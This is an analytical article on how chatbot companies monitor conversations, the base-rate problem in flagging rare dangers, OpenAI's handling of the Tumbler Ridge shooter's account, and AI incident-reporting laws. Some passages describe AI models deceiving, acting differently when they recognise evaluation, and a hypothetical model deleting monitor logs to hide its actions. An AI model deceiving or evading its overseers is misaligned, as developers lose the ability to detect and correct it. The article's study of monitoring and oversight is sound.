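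Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to disempower users. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations and kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe signs of this potential. A larger model then rated what remained. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The rate for a companion app would presumably be closer to 8%.

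The 95% agreement within one level is weaker than it sounds, because there are only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human label except "severe". A rule requiring companies to report severe cases would depend on telling "severe" from "moderate", and a classifier could confuse the two every time without lowering the 95%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. They studied single conversations, so they could not see patterns across months and usually could not see what users did afterwards.

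OpenAI's 0.15% figure describes users' attachment to the chatbot, not the chatbot's behavior. Platformer calculated that it meant 1.2 million people a week at the time, but some of them may have become attached to a chatbot that did nothing wrong. A manipulative chatbot might also mislead people who feel no attachment to it.

### Deception leaves more evidence

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. A monitor can read this text and compare it with the answer. If the chain of thought shows that a search found nothing but the answer cites three studies, the monitor can flag the mismatch without having to infer anyone's feelings. This probably helps explain why the figures for deception are fairly good.

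The monitor's flags are still much more reliable for estimating how common deception is than for identifying which responses are deceptive. Suppose it flagged 210 of 10,000 responses (2.1%), with the same precision and recall as in OpenAI's tests. Of those 210, 170 would be deceptive and 40 would not, and the monitor would miss another 32 deceptive responses. The true total would be 202, which is close to 210 because the wrong flags and the misses nearly cancel out. But anyone who acted on the individual flags would be wrong about one time in five.

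Some deception is also trivial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations among the deceptive behaviours it tests for. That is worth fixing, but it is far less serious than the deception that developers must report under California's SB 53.

A monitor may also have a higher error rate in live use than in tests. AEI notes that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated, and that it deceived more often when it did not recognize this.

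### Reporting one's own product

A company that reports manipulation by its model is accusing its own product instead of a user. The fine under Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the report might also help someone who sues the company.

The previous section's threshold formula shows how this affects a company that considers only its own interests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless report about its own model harms the company nine times as much as a missed case, because the report brings bad publicity and investigations, while few people will ever find out about a missed case. The company would then report only cases it thought at least 90% likely to be real. For violent users the ratio might be reversed, since a needless referral mostly harms the user and a missed case could lead to a lawsuit, and the threshold would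 then be 10%. The same company could send the police too many reports and the regulator too few.

Users are unlikely to correct this by complaining. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, and these users often showed signs of regret. People who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly.

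A company may also profit from the behaviour. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, as unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, the users a company would most need to worry about are among its most engaged customers.

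Article 5 gives companies reasons both to look for manipulation and to avoid looking. Under the Commission's guidelines, it matters whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took precautions. A company that finds manipulation and fixes it promptly has a good defence, but one that finds it and does nothing has created evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not measure it at all.

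Anthropic and OpenAI measured such problems and published unflattering results, though apparently no law required it. But they published totals, without identifying any particular conversation as a violation. The companies also chose the definitions, ran the monitors and checked the monitors' accuracy themselves.

### What a regulator can learn from these flags

A regulator should treat one manipulation flag as a reason to ask questions about the model, but it is poor evidence that the model harmed anyone. Akbulut and colleagues found that even the number of manipulative cues was a poor guide to their effect. In experiments with 10,101 people, a model told to use such cues was often no more persuasive than one given only a hidden goal. In conversations about public policy, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while maligning others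 was associated with more change in beliefs.

A regulator can learn more from many flags together than from a single flag, provided the monitor's error rates stay steady. If flags triple the week after a company updates its model, the update deserves attention even if half the flags are wrong. Slower changes are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but they could not tell whether the models had changed, more vulnerable people had started giving feedback, or users had become more willing to confide.

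Comparing companies by their number of flags could punish the one that searches most thoroughly. A fairer comparison would apply the same definition and monitor to similar conversations from each company. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that others could make such comparisons. The regulator would also need to know how often human raters agreed on cases near the reporting threshold, because agreement on obvious cases is weak evidence of agreement on close ones.

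To enforce Article 5, an authority must also link the technique to actual or likely significant harm, and the transcript usually ends before any harm appears. According to the guidelines, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. In the companion-app case, the complaint might come from the sister, who would know about the missed dinners but not what the chatbot had said. If the company had kept records, the authority could use them to find out.

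## What small error rates become at the scale of a chatbot

The sister's complaint would concern one chatbot user, and an official could read all of it. A monitor examines every user's conversations, so an authority that relied on it would need to know how many flags to expect and how many would be correct.

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of exchanges, so precision depends only on the three rates in the earlier formula: recall, the base rate and the false positive rate. The formula is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something (here, a real danger) in light of evidence (here, a flag). A service with a billion exchanges a day therefore has the same precision as one with a thousand if the rates are the same, but it wrongly flags many more people.

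### A billion exchanges a day

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so a billion exchanges a day is a realistic round number for a large chatbot. This example assumes two invented numbers: one exchange in ten million is truly reportable, and the monitor's recall is 90%. It also assumes a false positive rate of 0.05%, the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a weapons monitor on live traffic.

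There are then 100 reportable exchanges a day. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, or about 500,000. About one flag in 5,600 is therefore correct.

Human reviewers then read the flags. At two minutes each, this would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Suppose the reviewers do very good work, keeping 80% of the true cases and only 0.5% of the false ones. The company then sends 72 correct reports and 2,500 wrong ones. About 97% of its reports are wrong, even though the monitor cleared 99.95% of the harmless exchanges before the reviewers began.

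Odds make it easier to see why. The odds that an exchange is reportable start at ten million to one against. A flag multiplies them by recall ÷ false positive rate, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,800. If the flag survives review, they are multiplied by another 160 (0.8 ÷ 0.005). The combined factor of 288,000 is strong evidence by most standards, but it still leaves the odds at about 35 to one against.

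OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or a little over two a day. The company in the example sends more than a thousand times as many, so OpenAI is evidently not forwarding everything its reviewers can't rule out. But we can't tell from the count how precise its referrals were or how many dangerous users it missed, because OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or how many conversations they came from.

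### Why false positives matter more than misses

The argument comes from computer security, where *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to systems that search a network's logs for signs of hackers. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy without considering how rare the danger is. For example, if a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

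Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions instead, that share would fall to 58%. If it still caught every intrusion but its false alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits how well such a system performs. The false alarm rates of several detectors at the time were 10 to 1,000 times too high.

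The same is true of the chatbot example. The table shows the precision of the company's reports for different base rates and false positive rates, with the same recall and reviewers.

| Base rate | False positive rate 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million | 22% | 74% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |

Making danger ten times as common has the same effect as cutting the false positive rate to a tenth. Recall matters far less. If the monitor caught all 100 reportable exchanges instead of 90, the top left figure would rise only from 2.8% to 3.1%. A company has little control over how many dangerous people use its chatbot, so its best option is to lower the false positive rate. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, though, because the false flags that a better monitor still raised would be harder for reviewers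 to clear.

A legislature can change the base rate by changing what counts as reportable. Futurism's *By the Numbers* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicide planning or intent. If the law made those conversations reportable, precision could be quite high, but with 800 million weekly users, the authority would have 1.2 million real cases a week to handle.

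Published tests often assume far higher rates of danger than those in the table. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that just met this standard would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. At a base rate of one in ten million, about one in 370,000 of its flags would be right. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, cautions that precision measured on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see.

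Monitors for manipulation have much higher error rates than monitors for weapons. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked ten language models to judge whether replies were manipulative, without specifying a kind of manipulation. The models' false positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate but missed 52% of the manipulative replies. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, only about 1.6% of o3's flags would be correct, and the other nine models would do worse. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.4 still wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless replies. The test was fairly easy, since each manipulative reply was overt and stood alone.

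### When a doubtful report is worth sending

A report that is probably wrong may still be worth sending, because a missed attack can do much more harm than a needless inquiry. By the earlier formula, the threshold probability for reporting is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the harm a correct report would prevent.

The threshold varies widely with the harm done by missed errors and needless flags. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) assumes that a missed error in a customer-service reply costs $50 and a needless flag costs $0.42, which puts the threshold at 0.8%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured these effects by inserting warning tags into a small model's reasoning. The tags helped when a step was wrong but disrupted sound steps, so acting on them made the model less accurate unless at least 56–59% were right.

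In reporting, the harm from false reports and the harm from missed cases fall on different people. If false reports cost the company nothing, its reporting threshold is zero, so it should report everything with any chance of being dangerous. In practice, reports cost something to file. Suppose each costs the company $10, and it pays a $1 million fine for every reportable case it fails to report. Its threshold is then about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Even an unreviewed flag, which is right about once in 5,600 times, is well above that threshold.

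So the company would forward all 500,000 flags a day, at a cost of about $5 million. Human review would eliminate nearly all of that cost, but the reviewers would also dismiss 18 true cases, leading to $18 million in fines. The company would lose money on review even if the reviewers worked for free. This result depends on how often missed cases are discovered. If the company expected to be fined for only one in ten, the 18 dismissals would cost it $1.8 million on average, and review would save money if it cost less than about $6 a flag.

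For society, a false report also takes up an officer's time and harms a user who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example, where a needless police visit did 250 units of harm and a miss did 1,000, the right threshold was 20%, which is 20,000 times the company's. Economic models of excessive reporting by banks start from a similar gap.

The best threshold for society also depends on what the recipient does with a report. If an official only spends a few minutes reading it, a needless report might do 1 unit of harm instead of 250, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%. The reports in the example have a 2.8% chance of being right, so they would be worth reading, if the official has time, but not worth a visit.

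### What an agency with limited time can reach

Suppose the agency can examine 500 reports a day and picks them at random because it cannot tell which are the strongest. The table compares three policies the company could adopt. Under the strict policy, reviewers keep only half of the true flags and 0.05% of the false ones. The ordinary policy is the one in the main example.

| Policy | Reports a day | True cases among them | True cases the agency reaches |
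|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict review | 295 | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary review | 2,572 | 72 | 14 |
| No review | 500,090 | 90 | 0.09 |

The company forwards the fewest true cases under the strict policy, but the agency reaches more true cases under it than under any other policy. If the company forwards every flag, the agency finds about one true case every eleven days.

In general, an agency that receives more reports than the K it can examine each day reaches K × precision true cases a day. An extra report lowers this number if it is less likely to be true than the average report already waiting. If the agency can examine every report, extra weak reports waste some of its time but do not displace any true cases.

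If the agency could rank the 2,572 reports reliably enough to put all 72 true ones among the first 500, it would reach all 72, and the ordinary policy would then be better than the strict one. But ranking them requires information that separates true cases from convincing false ones, and a company that forwards its flags unread has not gathered that information. Scores from different companies' monitors also may not be comparable.

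Officials' capacity to review reports depends on their attention as well as their hours. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and other plants which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars have long known to test an alarm while a building is in normal use, because guards are used to false alarms then. Officials who found that 97 of every 100 reports were mistaken might read the other three carelessly.

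The shortage of reviewers can begin inside the company. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a "tiny group" had millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and could not keep up with the disturbing content.

Summary scores for monitors can hide this problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models detect insider threats at a simulated company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but DeepSeek escalated three people while Llama escalated 41. A security team with time for five investigations could use DeepSeek but not Llama.

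### How narrow rules and repeated flags can help

All of these calculations treat a broad category of danger and judge each exchange alone. A company can do much better than that.

A narrower rule could cover, for instance, only explicit threats against a named person on a particular date. Suppose half of the reportable exchanges fit the rule, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in ten million. It would then raise 45 correct flags and 100 wrong ones a day, a precision of 31% before human review, compared with 0.018% for the broad monitor. But it would miss 55 of the 100 reportable exchanges. OpenAI's flexible referral criteria are meant to avoid such misses.

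Another option is to wait for repeated signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that, in computer networks, acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

Suppose the billion daily exchanges come from 100 million accounts, with ten each. Suppose also that the 3,000 reportable exchanges in a 30-day month come from 300 dangerous people, who write ten each, and that the company escalates an account only after five flags in a month. With 90% recall, nearly all of the 300 dangerous accounts reach five flags. A harmless account has 300 exchanges a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a wrong flag, so it averages 0.15 flags. If the errors are independent, only about 54 harmless accounts reach five. Precision is then about 85%, with the same monitor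 and no human review.

But the errors are not independent. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless accounts belong to crime novelists and others whose ordinary work looks dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of their exchanges. These people add only 0.4% to the month's false flags, so the monitor's overall error rate barely changes. But about 7,200 of them reach five flags, and precision falls from 85% to 4%.

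Reviewers can correct much of this, because an account with five flags gives them a history to read, and a novel in progress should be fairly easy to recognize. If they again keep 80% of the true cases and 0.5% of the false ones, the company sends 240 correct reports and about 36 wrong ones. Precision is 87%, and the agency receives about nine reports a day instead of 2,572. The five-flag threshold helps mainly by reducing the reviewers' workload from 15 million flags a month to about 7,500 accounts, which a small team could read properly.

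One of OpenAI's referrals seems to have relied on this kind of evidence. Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer over two months of ChatGPT messages in which, they allege, he talked about killing his young son and attacking the police. According to Rijo, OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

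Waiting for a pattern gives a dangerous person more time to act, and it biases detection towards people who write a lot. The user who asked about the car park on a single evening might never reach five flags.

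## How a company decides whether to tell the police

An OpenAI reviewer who reads a flagged conversation has to decide whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the police should know. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user without telling the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and calls to make AI companies report dangerous users have grown since.

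### From a flag to a call

In the process that OpenAI described in April 2026, reviewers can ban a user who broke the rules, while investigators apply structured criteria to the most serious cases and notify the police of any imminent and credible risk to others. A reviewer can usually find a broken rule in the text itself, since a threat can break OpenAI's rules whether or not the user means it. But to decide whether to refer someone to the police, an investigator has to predict what that person will do, which depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether they can get a gun. OpenAI also limits how much user information its reviewers can see, which protects the many people whom the monitor flags by mistake but gives reviewers less information to judge from.

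OpenAI did not list the structured criteria or give a numerical threshold for "credible". The published wording would fit whether its investigators refer anyone they think is 5% likely to attack or only people above 50%.

OpenAI has changed its practice more than the wording of its rule. Under an earlier version described by Gizmodo, a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Investigators probably wouldn't have referred the car park user to the police before, because that user mentioned no weapon or date, but they might now.

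OpenAI can also alert people other than the police. If a teenager has linked an account to a parent's and reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to help. In April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. A mistaken message to a parent does much less harm than a mistaken visit from the police, so under the earlier threshold formula OpenAI can alert a parent on weaker evidence. But these alerts are mainly for users in distress, and a parent may not be able to stop someone who is planning to hurt others.

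### Anthropic's referrals, and the few published counts

Brinsa (2026), a consultant, writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do with a threatening conversation, but not who decides, how quickly they decide or what threshold they apply. Brinsa collected press reports of two referrals.

On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic contacted the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned his account. The man said he had been joking. By early September the police had not arrested him.

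Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, and the company reported her after its staff read them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and mentioned a gun, so we can learn little from these cases about how Anthropic handles vaguer threats. In the first, the company was reporting a threat against its own staff, which almost any business would do whatever its policy. Although both threats were explicit, it is still unclear whether either user was dangerous.

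OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 appears to be the only count of violence referrals that a chatbot company has published. OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and, as Rijo points out, supported this with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer's arrest and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 can't show how often a referral was justified, particularly since the farmer denies guilt.

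OpenAI counts other kinds of disclosure more carefully. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from authorities for user data in that period, up from 10 in the previous six months, when OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. So OpenAI now seems to contact the police about violence far more often than the police contact OpenAI in an emergency, and its own judgment about whom to report seems to matter more than its policy on answering requests.

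### The account OpenAI banned

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), which also revealed that OpenAI had banned her before the attack.

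The best evidence of what OpenAI did is a February 26 letter from its vice president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's monitor detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both banning it and referring it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

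O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" and had loosened its referral criteria before the letter. Under the looser criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June.

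The dates suggest that OpenAI made that change before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to recently banned accounts, and this account would have qualified. Apparently it did not. Rechecking old cases takes much less work than building a better monitor, because reviewers have already found and read them.

The Canadian government later obtained a promise of this kind when Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early March. Altman agreed that the company would review past cases to see whether any warranted a report under the new criteria. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by the law professor Robert Diab, describes this promise and others, including a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). O'Leary had also committed OpenAI to checking its monitors' thresholds periodically. In the spring Altman wrote to the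 people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI and the people suing it agree that the company banned the account and did not call the police, but they disagree about what happened inside the company.

The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's government, which filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected this advice. It argues that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has found any of this to be true. OpenAI maintains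 that the case did not meet its threshold, but the company could have concluded this even if some of its staff disagreed.

There are now 41 suits, 30 of them filed in early September by witnesses to the shooting. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for those 30 because, he said, it had walked away from mediation. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books.

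One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed in the shooting, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge accepted Stacey's argument, companies could face a duty to warn that no legislature had imposed on them.

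On December 3 the judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs on December 8, except for the passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep all of the logs sealed. The judge found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that ChatGPT falls under the Stored Communications Act, the federal privacy law whose emergency exception lets a provider warn the police. If the Act does not cover chatbots, a company can warn the police without needing an exception, and users have less protection against needless reports. But the finding came in a dispute over sealing documents, so it may not settle whether the Act applies.

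British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The chat logs may help outsiders judge whether the reviewers should have been alarmed, but outsiders can't tell from them how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

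### Would a duty to report have changed the outcome?

Supporters of a duty to report can point out that OpenAI did the hard part of detection. Its monitor picked one account out of hundreds of millions, and a person read it eight months before the attack. The company didn't tell the police because the account fell below its threshold for reporting. It's reasonable to doubt that a private company should set that threshold alone, since it bears little of the harm from a mistake.

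But a law that required companies to report every imminent and credible threat would have changed nothing if OpenAI had applied it as it applied its own rule, because the company had concluded that the account did not meet that standard. OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent in June, since the attack came the following February. A legal duty would have covered this case only if it had a lower threshold that did not require imminence.

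Which rule would have helped also depends on whether the disputed allegation is true. If managers overruled reviewers who had recommended a referral, a different threshold might not have helped, but letting trained reviewers refer cases without a manager's approval might have. That change would have made no difference if the reviewers themselves saw no credible threat.

Diab opposes a legal duty, and begins by noting that the police already knew about the shooter, while OpenAI knew only what she had typed. Officers had made several mental health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned to get them back.

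This makes it less certain that a call would have prevented the attack, because people with far more information had not prevented it. But it could also have made a call more useful, because an officer who knew about the hospital stays and the guns might take a threat more seriously than a reviewer in California would. If the call had come while someone was deciding whether to return the guns, it might have affected that decision. Nobody can tell from the public record which effect would have been larger.

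Diab argues more broadly that companies see only fragments of language. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's intent, capability, psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and still find threats difficult to judge. A chatbot company usually has almost none of this information. It also sees huge amounts of violent language from novelists, gamers and people who are venting. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but Diab thinks these duties aren't comparable because an AI company would have to predict a crime from words alone.

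The argument is stronger against letting companies make the final judgment than against letting them pass information on. The police can look up a criminal record or a gun licence in minutes, so someone who thinks companies lack context could conclude that companies should report more and leave more of the decisions to the police. Diab answers that the police, who are already short of time, would then have to collect the missing context for every ambiguous report. The earlier caseload calculations suggest that this is a serious problem. A triage body could take on some of the work, but Diab objects that it too would receive only fragments, and that the system would still depend on companies scanning private conversations. But OpenAI already scans them without any legal duty, so refusing to create a duty would not end the scanning.

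Diab would prefer governments to negotiate voluntary standards with AI companies and have police and mental health experts help write them. Without the threat of fines, companies would have less reason to over-report. The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI already had voluntary standards in June 2025, and the public learned how they worked only because a massacre followed.

### Why one miss cannot set the threshold

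Journalists and lawyers found the flag on this account by investigating the shooting. The public doesn't know about the harmless users whose accounts looked like this one, because there was no attack to investigate.

Their number determines whether OpenAI's threshold was wrong. By the earlier threshold formula, adjusted for the chance that a report fails to prevent the attack, a referral is worthwhile when

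harmless accounts per dangerous account < chance that a report prevents the attack × (harm of an attack ÷ harm of a needless police visit)

Suppose that an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit. If a report would always prevent the attack, OpenAI should refer accounts like this one as long as there are fewer than 10,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one. If a report would prevent only one attack in ten, which is the kind of doubt Diab raises, the limit falls to 1,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

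| Harmless accounts per dangerous one | A report always prevents the attack | A report prevents one attack in ten |
|---:|---|---|
| 100 | Refer | Refer |
| 5,000 | Refer | Do not refer |
| 100,000 | Do not refer | Do not refer |

The Tumbler Ridge account could belong in any of these rows. Reading its messages more closely would help only if they contained something that set it apart from the harmless accounts. Someone who thinks an attack is a million times as bad as a needless visit would refer the account to the police in every row, but would have to accept 100,000 needless visits for each dangerous person. The police might not be able to make that many visits.

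Even a well-chosen threshold will miss some attackers. Suppose OpenAI referred to the police everyone with more than a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and 100,000 users each had half that chance. The company would refer none of them, and about five would go on to attack. Each case would look like an obvious mistake afterwards. If OpenAI lowered the threshold after each one, it would end up referring nearly everybody its monitor flagged.

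OpenAI loosened its criteria enough to catch this account, but it has not said how many other accounts the looser criteria catch. It gave no referral count for any quarter before the third quarter of 2026. A count from early 2025, under the older criteria, would give a rough idea of how many more people it now refers. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. According to Rijo, the first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not said which figures it will include.

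The second look at past cases could be more informative, because enough time has passed for some of the outcomes to be known. If 500 old accounts met the new criteria and one of their owners had since attacked someone, that would be 499 harmless accounts for each dangerous one, and referring them all would be worthwhile under either column of the table. If 50,000 accounts met the criteria and still only one owner had attacked someone, it would be worthwhile under neither. OpenAI can count the accounts itself, but it would need the police to tell it what their owners went on to do.

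## What current and proposed laws require companies to report

No AI law covered OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, but these would not have changed the decision, because they cover catastrophes and models that deceive their developers or escape their control. Canada's Bill C-34 covers violent users, but it would only require companies to disclose how they decide whom to report.

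### The rules side by side

The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All three use the list of "critical safety incidents" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice adds detailed deadlines. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which was law on December 4.

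| Rule | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer by its model | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
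| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
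| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach (Code) | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, even without harm; one further trigger requires harm | 72 hours | Commerce Department | $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | House bill, since revised |
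| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Before release | New Commerce Department regulator | The government can block the model | Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators work inside the company | Most measures start after 18 months | New Commerce Department regulator | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), match California's almost word for word, so an incident reportable in one state will usually be reportable in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6.

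All three states require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's version of this rule is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The fines are also small for companies of that size. If a company expected to lose $5 million in business by reporting an incident, a $1 million fine alone would not persuade it to report, even if it were certain to be caught. The risk to its reputation might persuade it, since the public would probably judge a hidden incident more harshly than a reported one.

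### When the clock starts

Under all four regimes that legislatures have passed, the duty to report begins with an incident, and a monitor's flag alone does not trigger it. But a flag may be how the company finds out about an incident, and the laws differ on how soon after that the reporting period begins.

Suppose a model used inside the company that developed it deletes the logs that the company's monitor reads. The monitor flags the deletion on January 4, 2027. An engineer reads the flag on January 7 and sees that the model deleted the logs to hide its actions. On January 13, the safety team concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

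California's SB 53 requires the report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident but does not define "discovering." The report is due on January 22 if the engineer discovered the incident, or January 28 if the safety team did.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The engineer probably knew enough on Thursday, which would make the report due on Sunday, January 10, three days before the safety team reached its conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company in either state therefore can't gain time by delaying its decision about whether an incident occurred.

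A company might still be able to delay reporting by leaving the flag unread. It probably hasn't "learned" what is in a file that nobody has opened, and none of the three laws sets a deadline for reviewing flags.

### A flagged exchange with no harm

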